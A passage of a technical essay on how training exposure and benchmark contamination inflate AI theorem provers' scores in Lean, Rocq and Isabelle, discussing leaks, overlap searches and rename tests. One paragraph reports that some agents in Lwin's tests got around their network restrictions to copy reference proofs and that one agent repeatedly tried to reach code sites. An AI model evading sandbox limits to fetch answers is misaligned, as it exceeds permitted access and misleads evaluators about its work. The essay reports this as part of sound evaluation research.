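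Rocq offers a somewhat better test, because AI developers have paid it less attention. Viennot and colleagues chose it partly because they could not rule out that leading models had trained with existing Lean tools. Claude Sonnet 5 proved 50% of the miniF2F problems in Rocq and GPT-5.6 Terra proved 54% when they could only compile whole files. With tools that displayed the current goal, undid steps and added hints to error messages, they proved 80% and 88%. One of the tools tries a list of automatic tactics and solves 21% of the problems by itself, so not all of the gain came from filling gaps in the models' knowledge of Rocq.

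The researchers then built the same tools for Lean and tested Sonnet 5 on 60 PutnamBench problems. This time the tools did not help. The model solved 33% of the problems both with them and with the compiler alone, and 42% with an established set of Lean tools. Sonnet may need less help in Lean than in Rocq, or the Putnam problems may be too hard for these tools to make a difference. The model may also have trained with the established tools, in which case exposure to an interface, as well as to a language, can raise a score.

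Arkoudas and Batzoglou's argument is therefore strongest for small models and for tests in which a model writes a whole proof without feedback. An agent can look up a theorem, read an error message and try again, so it doesn't have to learn Lean from one prompt.

Fluency in a formal language is partly a mathematical skill. Someone who writes Lean has to state every assumption, choose the right level of generality and notice what happens when n is 0. Knowing that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality exists and what it assumes is mathematical knowledge, but knowing that Mathlib calls one version `norm_inner_le_norm` is not. Habits of proof are a mix of the two. The hint about (a − b)² is the central idea of the usual proof, whereas trying ten automatic tactics until one works involves very little argument. So a Lean score can fairly measure skill in formal mathematics and still be a poor way to compare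 the reasoning of models with different training.

### How much formal code is available

Public counts give a rough idea of what models could have seen. *Llemma* reports the size of each language in its training corpus. *Hidden Theorems*, a blog post from January 2026, counts GitHub files that contain theorems or similar statements. Two groups that trained provers also counted their sources: Xu and colleagues, who designed MiniLang, and Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWala*, which presents a system for both Lean and Rocq.

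| Source | Unit | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llemma*, October 2023 | Tokens | 286 million | 1,090 million | 282 million |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Lines or proofs | 1.2 million lines | 5.4 million lines, 356,000 proofs | 197,000 proofs |
| Thakur and colleagues, 2025 | Training tokens | 99 million | None | 171 million |
| *Hidden Theorems*, January 2026 | GitHub files | 251,000 | 183,000 (with HOL Light) | 339,000 |

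The rows are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues decline to put such figures on one scale because a fair comparison would need the same tokenizer, a dated copy of each library and a rule for removing duplicates. The GitHub count is especially rough. Its search for Isabelle and HOL Light includes every `.ml` file containing a word such as "prove" or "lemma", so it can also count ordinary OCaml programs, which have the same file ending. The count's author also notes that many older Isabelle proofs are not on GitHub.

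Even so, a lack of code does not explain Isabelle's position in research, since the *Llemma* corpus contained nearly four times as much Isabelle as Lean in 2023.

Public counts also leave out most of the proofs that developers generate for training. DeepSeek-Prover's developers, for example, had models write formal statements and their proofs, and kept the proofs that Lean accepted. AI-written Lean is now being published too, and some of these proofs are longer than Mathlib. Current models may therefore have seen much more Lean than the table shows.

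### Lean 3, Lean 4 and renamed theorems

More exposure can also hurt, if the code is out of date. In Lean 3, the even-numbers theorem would look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : is_even m) (hn : is_even n) :
  is_even (m + n) :=
begin
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm,
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn,
  use a + b,
  rw [ha, hb, mul_add],
end
```

The argument is the same as before, but Lean 4 rejects this text. Lean 4 has no `begin … end` blocks and doesn't put commas after tactics. Many names also changed when Mathlib moved to Lean 4, usually in capitalization, such as from `nat` to `Nat`. Files in both versions end in `.lean`, so selecting files by extension mixes the two, as in the GitHub count above. A model trained on such a mixture can easily start a proof in one version and continue in the other.

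Names have kept changing within Lean 4. Mathlib usually keeps an old name working for some months, with a warning, and then deletes it. A change of meaning under the same name is harder to spot. Mathlib's `pow_succ` used to state that aⁿ⁺¹ = a · aⁿ and now states that aⁿ⁺¹ = aⁿ · a. A model that learned the old version will get an error from a proof that was once correct, so the same model can score lower on a newer release of Mathlib.

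Isabelle's archive also changes. Xu and colleagues moved the 3,000 goals of the PISA test set from a 2022 version of the archive to a 2025 version and had to drop the goals that no longer existed, which left 2,962.

Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, tested models on 600 goals from software verification. More than 24% of the models' Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors, and at least 9% of the attempts failed because they used a constant or theorem that didn't exist. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of exposure, because the goals are long formulas generated by a program and some proofs failed only because of mismatched parentheses. The 9% figure also doesn't separate outdated names from invented ones.

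Models can also carry habits from one language to another. GPT-o4-mini often tried to prove a whole Rocq goal with `why3`, a tactic that doesn't exist in Rocq. Why3 is the verification program that had produced the goals. While developing their Rocq tools, Viennot and colleagues tested a feature called "Lean-ism hints", which, judging by its name, deals with Lean habits in Rocq proofs. It turned seven failed attempts out of 120 into successes and five successes into failures, so its effect was small at best.

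### Why research moved from Isabelle to Lean

Isabelle had more code and stronger automation than Lean, and its declarative language, Isar, suits models. But Isabelle experts and researchers who had switched to Lean told Xu and colleagues that Isabelle had no software for running many interactive sessions at once, as machine learning requires, and that Isar was hard for models to learn.

Thakur and colleagues ran into the first problem. Lean and Rocq can run one tactic at a time, and the researchers could copy a half-finished proof with little overhead and try a different tactic in each copy. Isabelle processes a proof as part of a whole document, and the available server needed a full installation and a saved memory image for each copy, which came to tens of gigabytes. This made it impractical to try many tactics in parallel, so the large experiments covered only Lean and Rocq. The researchers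 consider this a solvable engineering problem.

Researchers therefore left Isabelle largely for practical reasons, but the move has probably widened the gap in exposure. Once the best-known tests were in Lean, developers had a reason to generate Lean proofs for training and to build tools for Lean agents. They could then train new models with those tools, as Mistral did with Leanstral. High scores in Lean partly reflect this investment.

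### MiniLang, a language new to the models

MiniLang shows what happens when a model has to learn new syntax but already knows the library. Isar has more than 29 commands and MiniLang has 16. A MiniLang proof of the even-numbers theorem would look roughly like this:

```text
INTRO
CONSIDER a where A: "m = 2 * a" END
CONSIDER b where B: "n = 2 * b" END
HAVE C: "m + n = 2 * (a + b)" END WITH A B
END WITH C
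```

`INTRO` makes the lemma's assumptions available. `CONSIDER` introduces a number with a given property, and `HAVE` states an intermediate claim. Each `END` calls an improved version of Sledgehammer to prove the current claim, and `WITH` suggests facts for it to use. If the model suggests a fact that doesn't exist, Sledgehammer ignores it, so a misremembered name no longer makes a proof fail.

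Nobody had written any MiniLang, so Xu and colleagues made training data with a rule-based translator that has more than 20 stages. It names every unnamed fact, replaces words such as `this` with those names, and reduces the many ways of writing the same Isar step to one. It then converts the commands and removes tactics wherever Sledgehammer can replace them. The researchers checked each translated proof in Isabelle and discarded those that failed. Proofs with many intermediate claims failed more often. Nearly 43% of the archive's proofs were easy enough for the improved Sledgehammer to need only a single `END`.

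The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Llemma and one from an early DeepSeek prover. The earlier training data for both included Isabelle but not MiniLang. The table shows the percentage of PISA goals that each model proved on its first attempt.

| Language | Improved Sledgehammer | DeepSeek-based | Llemma-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar | No | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| MiniLang | No | 35.5 | 35.2 |
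| Isar | Yes | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| MiniLang | Yes | 69.1 | 68.0 |

The reported improvement of "up to 29%" is in percentage points. The DeepSeek-based model rose from 40.2% to 69.1%, a relative increase of about 72%. Most of the gain came from the improved Sledgehammer tool. When Isar had it too, MiniLang led by only about five points. Without it, MiniLang did three to five points worse than Isar, partly because each MiniLang tactic acts on only one goal. A model then has to keep track of how many goals remain, and 37% of the failures occurred because the proof ended too early.

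Only about one of the five points came from fewer syntax errors. The rest came from proofs that were more often correct in substance, for example because Sledgehammer could prove more of the intermediate claims.

The models learned MiniLang in only about 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors, and afterwards they did better in it than in Isar, which they had known for longer. The DeepSeek-based model had probably even seen PISA proofs in Isar, which should have favored Isar. A model that already knows the library evidently needs little training to learn new syntax. This doesn't contradict Arkoudas and Batzoglou, however, because the models learned from a large collection of translated proofs and not from a prompt.

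### From Lean to Rocq and back

Of what a model learns from exposure to one language, habits of proof should transfer most easily to another, since they depend least on how the language is written. In *ProofWala*, Thakur and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small model (220 million parameters) to propose the next tactic, one on Lean, one on Rocq and one on both. The Lean data contained 237,000 proof steps from about 56,000 Mathlib theorems, and the Rocq data 206,000 steps from about 21,000 theorems. All three copies were trained for the same number of training steps, so the bilingual model was trained on each example fewer times. The prompt gave the current goal in the same format for both languages.

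The researchers then used each model to guide a search for complete proofs. The table shows the share of theorems proved within five attempts. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Test theorems | One language | Both languages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (Lean, 991 theorems) | 28.3% | 30.6% | 0.018 |
| MathComp (Rocq, 536) | 30.2% | 30.5% | 0.355 |
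| GeoCoq (Rocq, 505) | 34.5% | 35.8% | 0.135 |
| CompCert (Rocq, 501) | 20.8% | 22.0% | 0.191 |
| Category theory (Rocq, 101) | 45.5% | 53.5% | 0.008 |

The bilingual model did better in every comparison, but its lead was statistically significant only for Mathlib and category theory. Before the category theory test, the researchers trained both models further on 573 theorems from the same Rocq library, and the bilingual model then led by eight points, or eight theorems.

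Several of the category theory results that only the bilingual model could prove closely resembled theorems in the Lean training data. One states that an identity map is "monic", meaning it can be canceled from an equation. Mathlib has a similar theorem with a different name and notation. The model can't have copied the Rocq proof from Lean, so something more general than syntax must have carried over. But the gain may depend on having seen nearly the same theorem in another language, so it is weaker evidence of a general skill than it appears from the percentages. The bilingual model also tended to propose more valid tactics per goal and to search for longer.

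Transfer of this kind makes exposure harder to measure, because a model trained on a lot of Lean has some preparation for Rocq even if its training included little Rocq.

### The same goals in three proof assistants

Another way to look for an effect of exposure is to give a model the same goals in several languages. The 600 goals that Xu, Luan and colleagues used are suited to this. Half come from C programs such as parts of the Linux kernel, and half from small programs that are hard to verify. They wrote about 800 translation rules for each of Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, so that a goal would mean the same in all three.

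The table shows the percentage of goals that three general models proved within eight attempts. The last row shows the results for automatic tools alone, Sledgehammer in Isabelle and its counterpart CoqHammer in Rocq, with one run each.

| System | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.67 | 3.17 | 6.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.17 | 1.67 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 3.33 | 3.13 |
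| Automatic tool alone | Not tested | 5.67 | 18.00 |

These models did worst in Lean, even though most recent research has used it, so exposure to the language does not seem to have decided the outcome. The results don't show that the models know Isabelle better, because the order of the languages may have more to do with automation than with anything the models learned. Sledgehammer and CoqHammer involve no language model, yet Sledgehammer proved more than three times as many goals as CoqHammer.

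Training on Lean helped within Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which specializes in Lean proofs, proved 3.00% of the goals in eight attempts, more than any general model did in Lean. A model trained on MiniLang reached 11.46% in Isabelle with Sledgehammer's help, well below Sledgehammer alone.

All these numbers are small, and DeepSeek-V3.1's 1.67% in Lean is only ten goals. The 6.25% score in Isabelle doesn't match a whole number of goals out of 600 (it would be 37.5), so the researchers may have used a slightly different set of goals for the models in Isabelle.

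In their July 2026 survey, Jiang and colleagues warn against reading such rates as comparisons of models alone. Even when the goals are translated faithfully, a success rate also depends on the library, the automation, the interface and the budget. If Mathlib has a theorem that the Isabelle archive lacks, a step that takes one line in Lean can require a much longer proof in Isabelle. If Sledgehammer proves a claim in one command, a model working in Isabelle can skip ten lines that a model working in Lean has to write. If each copy of a proof assistant takes up tens of gigabytes, the same computer can test fewer attempts.

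### An experiment to isolate exposure

To measure the effect of exposure, a tester would have to change what a model has seen and keep everything else the same. That is easiest within one proof assistant. The tester would start with a base model whose training data contained no formal proofs and make four copies. Each copy would get the same amount of extra training, with ordinary program code making up any difference in length:

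| Copy | Extra training data | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary program code only | Nothing about Lean |
| B | Lean code about a computer-generated library of meaningless definitions | Syntax |
| C | The same, plus Mathlib's definitions and theorem statements without proofs | Syntax and library |
| D | The same, plus Mathlib's proofs | Syntax, library and habits of proof |

All four copies would then try to prove the same new theorems, with the same release of Mathlib, the same automatic tactics and the same budget. They would do this once without help and once with a manual, a search tool and Lean's error messages. Experts would also grade the copies' prose proofs of the same theorems, to check that the extra training had not changed their mathematical ability.

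If the prose grades stayed level while the Lean scores rose from A to D, exposure would explain the rise, and the gaps between the copies would show how much each kind of exposure contributed. If the search tool closed most of the gap between B and C, B would have failed mainly because it did not know the names it needed. Copy A would test Arkoudas and Batzoglou's claim. If it came close to D once it had the manual and the tools, a model could learn Lean during the test after all.

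Most of the expense would come from training the base model from scratch on data without formal proofs. A small model would be affordable, but it might learn much less from a manual than a leading model, so its results could exaggerate the importance of prior exposure.

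## Test problems and proofs in the training data

Contamination means that the training data contain a test's problems or their solutions. A model can learn Lean's syntax and library without it. Contamination distorts scores less in Lean and Isabelle tests than in tests that ask only for a final answer, because a model that has memorized the answer still has to write a proof that the kernel accepts. How much it helps the model depends on whether the training data contain only the problems or also their solutions.

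### Four kinds of leak

The 2006 Putnam problem discussed earlier is to prove that any set of n real numbers has a nonempty subset whose sum lies within 1/(n + 1) of a whole number. The prose version is very likely in a model's training data, since Putnam problems have been on the web for years. That version alone gives the model almost no advantage, because the test supplies the same information in the formal statement.

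A prose solution gives the model the idea. List the numbers in any order and take the n running totals: the first number, the first two added together, and so on. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal parts and note where the fractional part of each total falls. If one falls in the first or last part, that total is close enough to a whole number. Otherwise the n totals fall in the remaining n − 1 parts, so two of them fall in the same part. Their difference is a sum of some of the numbers and is close enough to a whole number. A model that remembers this argument still has to write it in Lean, which means putting the elements of a set in order and finding the right library theorem for "two of them fall in the same part".

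In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents 20 theorems from undergraduate to research level. Claude Opus 4.7 proved about 40% of them from the formal statement alone and about 70% with a detailed prose proof in the prompt. The difference gives an idea of how much a prose solution can help. A solution leaked into the training data would probably help this model less, because a proof in the prompt is easier to use than one half remembered.

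Older models could hardly write Lean, so they could do little with a prose solution. The methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried in 2024 proved almost none of the PutnamBench problems, although solutions to Putnam problems were already in books and on websites. Current models can write Lean, so remembering a prose solution helps them more.

A leaked formal statement can lead to a test proof in the training data even if no one has published a proof. The model sees the statement during the test anyway, but a developer who has it beforehand can let a model attempt it repeatedly, keep any proof that Lean accepts, and train on that. Zhu and colleagues made training data for daVinci-Prover in this way. They drew most of the problems from a collection of about 99,000 formal statements and kept about 36,000 good records of successful runs.

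A leaked formal proof helps most, since the model could repeat it. But the model would have to recall every line, and an old proof may fail on a newer release of Mathlib. Yousefzadeh and Cao tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, whose developers had trained it on the development half of miniF2F. With 32 attempts, it proved only 64% of those problems. In an experiment by Ospanov and colleagues, a version of the same model scored 50% on the test half, so training on the problems may have added about 14 points. This estimate is rough because the developers never disclosed how many of the proofs the model had seen.

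### How researchers look for overlap

Zhu and colleagues searched their source data for problems from the tests they planned to use. For Lean code, the search worked like this:

1. Delete all comments and proofs, which leaves only the theorem statements.
2. Convert the characters to a standard form and split the text into tokens.
3. Replace the theorem's name with a placeholder.
4. Look for exact matches with every available version of each test statement.
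5. Confirm a match automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because two people can easily write the same short theorem independently.
6. Remove the whole training example that contains the match, along with any copies.

A match also counted as confirmed if the original text was identical character for character, or if the data's own records linked an example to a test set. Prose problems had to match in full and contain at least 12 meaningful tokens. Near matches were reviewed manually and are not included in the counts below.

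| Test set | Problems in the test | Found in the source data | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 16 | 6.6% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 360 | 9 | 2.5% |
| ProofNet | 186 | 2 | 1.1% |
| ProverBench | 325 | 1 | 0.3% |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 1 | 0.1% |
| FATE | 350 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 2,137 | 29 | 1.4% |

MiniF2F probably comes first because much of the source data is competition problems, often from the same contests. The 29 problems made up at most 0.034% of the tokens, so a noticeable share of a test can appear in a tiny part of the training set.

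The procedure finds a renamed theorem but misses other small changes. If a training file contained the Putnam theorem with the set called `A` instead of `X`, the search would not confirm a match because the texts would differ. Because of the length rule, it could also miss a renamed copy of a very short problem, such as "the last digit of 2²⁰¹⁰ is 4".

Filtering of this kind also cannot remove what a model learned earlier. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen base models, which other developers had trained on enormous collections of text that may have included test problems. They then used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write much of the new training material, and that model may also have been trained on test problems.

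### What 16 overlapping problems can do to a score

The smaller daVinci-Prover model solved 229 of the 244 miniF2F problems, or 93.9%, with eight attempts at each. Its developers had removed the 16 overlapping problems before training. If they had left them in and the model had solved all 16 from memory, a total of 229 would still include 213 of the other 228 problems, or 93.4%. That is the lowest possible score on those 228, because the model would have to solve more of them to reach 229 if it failed any of the 16.

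Counting the 16 as failures gives 213 of 244, or 87.3%, which is probably too low. The model proved 93% of the other problems, so it could probably have proved at least some of the 16 without the leak.

The calculation is reassuring only about the 16 problems that the search found. If *m* of the problems had been in the training data and the model had solved them all, its score on the rest would be (229 − *m*)/(244 − *m*). For *m* = 100 this is 89.6%, and for *m* = 200 it is 65.9%. Nobody knows *m* for the base model's pretraining data. If prose solutions count, *m* could be close to 244, since most of miniF2F comes from published contests and exercises.

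Related problems are even harder to count. For Pythagoras-Prover, Leang and colleagues took their hardest training problems from the main sources of miniF2F (olympiads, AMC, AIME and the MATH collection) and had a model write variants of them. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out an overlap between families of similar theorems. Researchers can also rewrite the test problems to see whether a model's score falls, as discussed in the next section.

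### PutnamBench after people posted solutions

PutnamBench's maintainers asked users to keep formal proofs off the public web, but according to Viennot and colleagues, many Lean solutions are now on GitHub, and they could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 5 had trained on them. Lwin lists four systems that have solved all 672 problems, and two of them have public GitHub repositories. When a new model proves a PutnamBench theorem, an outsider can no longer tell whether it worked out the proof or reproduced one from its training data.

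Some evidence suggests that models don't simply recite these proofs. Viennot and colleagues rated the difficulty of the 60 PutnamBench problems in their Lean test by how many published systems had solved them. With the established Lean tools, Sonnet 5 solved 95% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. A model with perfect recall of posted proofs should have solved at least a few of the hard problems. However, Sonnet 5 had only five minutes per problem, and the proofs of the hard problems may have appeared after its training ended.

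An agent with internet access can look up a proof instead of remembering it. In Lwin's tests on software verification, some agents got around their restrictions and reached the reference proofs, either over the network or through other copies on the same computer. Their answers were 99 to 100% identical to the references. Lwin then blocked all connections except the one to the model's provider. In a later run, Numina-Lean-Agent tried to contact public code sites 425 times, on 26 of 86 tasks. It may have been looking for documentation, as agents often do, but a tester who leaves the network open can't know whether an agent is looking for documentation or proofs.

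Comparing texts does not reliably detect copying. Two people who prove a short theorem by the usual induction can write almost the same lines, and a model can copy an argument and rename everything in it. Lwin therefore uses similarity only to decide which proofs to inspect by hand.

### Random splits of Mathlib and the AFP

Some researchers make a test from a library, by holding out some of its theorems and training on the rest. If they choose the test theorems at random, many will have near-duplicates in the training set. Libraries often state a fact in several forms, for instance:

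- A ∩ (B ∪ C) = (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C)
- (A ∪ B) ∩ C = (A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C)

Almost the same proof works for a theorem and its near-duplicate. If 10% of the theorems are randomly assigned to the test set and the rest to the training set, a test theorem's near-duplicate has about a 90% chance of being in the training set. If the theorem has two near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to about 99%. Exact matching would not find them, because their statements differ from the test theorem's.

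A high score on a random split shows that a model can fill gaps in a library it was trained on. This ability is useful to people who write Mathlib, but the score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new subject. Testers can assess this better by holding out whole files of Mathlib or whole articles of the AFP. Yousefzadeh and Cao point to a stricter method in LeanDojo, an open toolkit for training Lean provers. LeanDojo can require every test proof to use at least one library theorem that no training proof uses.

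### Should test proofs be public?

Yousefzadeh and Cao want every new test set to include formal and informal proofs along with the statements. They argue that this would help catch errors, because a formal proof shows that a statement is provable. Without proofs, people took four years to find false statements in miniF2F. Published proofs would also help researchers who don't know Lean understand their models' failures. For example, a human proof of problem 6 from the 1985 IMO runs to about 1,200 lines, while one prover's failed attempt had three lines. Without the long proof, a researcher could not tell how far off the attempt was. While proofs stay secret, many groups also spend months writing the same ones.

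The argument for keeping test proofs secret is that nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Developers gather training data from across the web, so a public proof will probably end up in a model's training data, even if nobody intends it. The test then measures memory as well as reasoning, and scores rise until the test is no longer useful.

Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that memorizing formal proofs is hard. The best provers still had not solved most of miniF2F's IMO problems after the proofs were public. The two also point to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs whose public labels did not stop progress in computer vision. They think the underlying problem is that developers don't disclose their training data.

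The reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, because larger models can write and probably recall much longer proofs, and few leading developers have made their training data public. The ImageNet comparison also has a weakness, since researchers there could keep test images out of training, while test proofs on the web end up in a language model's training data unless someone removes them.

The argument about errors is still convincing, but it doesn't require publishing the proofs. A test's creators can prove every statement themselves and release only the statements. Ospanov and colleagues released their corrected miniF2F with a formal and an informal proof of every theorem, which was reasonable because nearly all of its problems had already been solved. *Eureka* presents a public proving service that solved 670 of the PutnamBench problems. Its developers take a middle course by sharing their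 recorded runs on request.

### Splits by date and fresh competitions

The simplest way to keep memorized proofs from affecting a test is to use problems newer than the model's training data, because a model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had written when its training ended.

Comparing an old model with a new one does not show whether seeing a test's problems or proofs in training raised the new model's score. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a test of verified programming in Lean, includes a trial with GPT-5.1, whose training data predate the test. GPT-5.1 completed fewer proofs than the newer models, but it may simply have been weaker. A better comparison would use one model on old and new problems of similar difficulty. This also fails once a system reaches 100%, as Lwin's did on PutnamBench, because its scores on the old and new problems are then the same.

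Competitions supply new problems every year. Axiom Math's prover solved eight of the 12 problems (67%) during the Putnam exam of December 2025, and all 12 within days. About a week before the exam, Logical Intelligence's prover had solved 76% of PutnamBench. The two percentages are hard to compare because the systems and time limits differed, and with only 12 problems the standard error of Axiom's 67% is about 14 points. But because the exam problems were new, Axiom's success on them cannot be due mainly to leaked solutions.

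Competition problems can serve as unseen tests only for a short time. Axiom has since published its proofs, and by May 2026 three systems had solved all 12 problems and a fourth had solved ten, according to *MerLean-Prover* (2026). A system tested that late may use a model trained on the solutions.

### Generated problems

A computer program can produce more problems than any training set could contain. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated two kinds of problem. In one, the language model must prove in Lean whether a small Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, ever stops. Mathematicians know the largest number of steps that a machine with up to four states can take before stopping. The generator runs each machine for one step more than this limit, and a machine that is still running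 will never stop.

With N states there are (4(N + 1))²ᴺ such machines, which is 64 for one state and 25.6 billion for four. The paper's figure of 4.3 billion for four states is too low. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proved 115 of 200 problems, and its score fell from 34 of 50 with one state to 25 of 50 with four. Three smaller provers that did well on older tests proved none.

The other kind requires a proof that two formulas for 32-bit numbers always agree, where the formulas mix arithmetic with logical operations on the binary digits. The same DeepSeek model proved 12 of 100 simpler equations with a list of helpful lemmas, and none without it. It failed to prove any of the 40 harder ones.

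These low scores don't show that contamination had inflated the models' results elsewhere, because the problems also look very different from competition mathematics. The open models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so their 16 attempts may have been worth little more than one. Automation also affected the results, because two of the successful proofs in the paper rely on `bv_decide`, which hands the problem to an outside solver even though the rules forbade such tactics.

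Generated problems also share a template. A developer could generate a million other small Turing machines, train a model on them and get a high score without any test problem leaking into the training data. The model would have learned the real but narrow skill of proving things about such machines.

### Hidden test sets

*Live Lean Triathlon* is close to a hidden test. Cao and colleagues looked for theorems with no formal proof online, collected 110, and restricted the theorems' public release. They plan to add 20 more every six months. Agents cannot search the web during a test. The researchers have complete formal proofs of 41 theorems, so any of the other 69 could still contain an unnoticed error that makes it unprovable.

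The test hides only the formal proofs. Of the 110 theorems, 93 come from Wikipedia and related lists of notable results, and a model has probably read prose proofs of many of them. Lean's own leaderboard, lean-eval, openly allows this. Its selection policy favors problems with a public prose solution, and later releases add new ones. Both tests therefore measure a model's ability to turn known mathematics into a formal proof more than its ability to find a new argument.

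But when test problems are kept secret, outsiders can't check the statements for the kinds of mistakes that auditors found in miniF2F and ProofNet. Testing a commercial model also requires sending the problems to the company that runs it, so each use may make them less secret.

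## Tests that change names, definitions and statements

When developers keep their training data secret, a tester can still check for memorization by changing the problems. The tester alters what a memorizing model would rely on, such as the names in a theorem or its exact wording, and keeps the mathematics as close to the original as possible. The model's score should then drop if it recalled its proofs and stay about the same if it worked them out.

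A score can also fall for reasons other than memory. The altered theorem may be false or need a longer proof, its prompt may be longer, or its definitions may not work with Lean's automatic tactics. A tester has to rule these out before attributing a drop to memory, and published tests vary widely in how far they do so.

### Scrambled names

The Natural Number Game is a popular Lean tutorial in which players prove the basic facts of arithmetic from a few axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled its names to make the Obfuscated Natural Number Game. One of the early theorems says that 0 + n = n. Without special notation, it and its proof look like this:

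```lean
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rw [add_zero]
  | succ d ih => rw [add_succ, ih]
```

With random names, the same theorem could become:

```lean
theorem qV7x (n : Kr9) : w3T pZm n = n := by
  induction n with
  | pZm => rw [t8Lq]
  | hY2 d ih => rw [b5Nc, ih]
```

The two proofs have identical steps, and Lean checks them in the same way. But the names no longer show that the theorem is about addition, so a model can use a memorized proof only if it recognizes the theorem by its structure. The prompt gave all the definitions and earlier theorems under their new names, along with a list of basic tactics such as `rw` and `induction`, so the model didn't need Mathlib or a powerful automatic tactic.

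Li used six noise levels, from 0 to 1. At level λ, the software replaced each character of a name with probability λ^2.5 and inserted or deleted characters less often. It therefore replaced about 2% of characters at level 0.2, 28% at 0.6 and all of them at 1. Five models attempted all 68 theorems five times at each level, without feedback from Lean.

GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001) lost accuracy when the names changed. For the three models that reason at length before answering, the differences between noise levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.31 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 0.16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.086 for GPT-5). Li concludes that these three kept the same accuracy, but the test cannot show that. It only checks whether the six averages differ more than repeated runs normally would, so it can easily miss a small, steady decline. The results also don't establish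 that Claude's accuracy dropped more than GPT-5's, even though only Claude's drop was significant.

All five models took significantly longer to answer when the names were scrambled. Li attributes the extra time to reconstructing what the names had conveyed. Some of it may have other causes. Random strings usually break into more tokens than English words do, and the recorded times include any delay on the provider's servers. Random names are also easier to miscopy, which could explain part of the lost accuracy.

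No model tried to translate the scrambled terms back into arithmetic, at least not in writing. Li also noticed that partly scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than fully scrambled ones, perhaps because a half-readable name is misleading. All five models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### Tao's own definitions

Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* constructs numbers, sets and limits from scratch, and his Lean version of the book often does the same instead of using Mathlib. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 150 exercises from the Lean version with versions that use Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1 drafted the Mathlib versions. Human reviewers judged 108 fully equivalent to Tao's and 31 nearly equivalent, and rewrote the other 11. The prompt for each Tao exercise included the definitions its statement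 needs to compile.

The table shows the percentage of exercises that each model solved.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3 | 70.7 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no reasoning | 128 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3 | 69.3 | 28.0 |
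| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0 | 60.7 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3 | 70.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0 | 64.7 | 12.7 |

Taylor and colleagues report an average drop of roughly 26% for the specialized provers (the first five rows). The figure is in percentage points, since the average score fell from 63.5% to 37.6%, a relative drop of about 41%. The general models in the last three rows mostly lost less, and GPT-5.1 solved more of the Tao exercises with eight attempts than any prover did with 128. These results make sense if training on large amounts of Mathlib-style Lean makes a prover dependent on Mathlib's definitions.

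The gap depends heavily on how many of Tao's definitions an exercise needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the models averaged 67.1% on Tao's version and 68.1% on Mathlib's. On the 34 that need at least ten, they averaged 6.4% on Tao's version and 53.4% on Mathlib's.

The gap also depends on the subject. Judging by the chapter results for the provers and GPT-5.1, about 80% of the total gap comes from the set theory chapter, where Tao's objects look very different from Mathlib's. That chapter supplies 64 of the 150 exercises. On the other 86, the average gap is about eight percentage points, and on the real numbers the models did slightly better with Tao's definitions (63% against 60%).

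One exercise on backwards induction is to prove that if P(m + 1) implies P(m) for every m, and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

In Tao's version, m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, and addition is defined by recursion on the first number. So 0 + m = m by definition, but m + 0 = m and m + (a + 1) = (m + a) + 1 each need a small proof by induction. Mathlib already has both facts, and its automatic tactics can use them. A reader of Tao's book would also have them by this point, as earlier lemmas, but the model had only the definitions.

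The two versions of an exercise can therefore be equivalent but take different amounts of work to prove. Part of the drop comes from missing lemmas and from automation that doesn't apply to Tao's objects. The longer prompt may also contribute, since the Mathlib versions had no extra definitions. Adding ten irrelevant definitions to each Mathlib version would show the effect of length alone. Still, the missing facts about addition take only a few lines each, and 128 failures in a row suggest that the prover is bad at proving the lemmas it needs when the library doesn't supply them.

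Taylor and colleagues also gave the provers Tao's statements without the definitions, and the scores fell further. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, for example, solved 46 exercises instead of 74. Every prover did better with the definitions in this comparison, although the paper suggests that local definitions can make provers perform worse.

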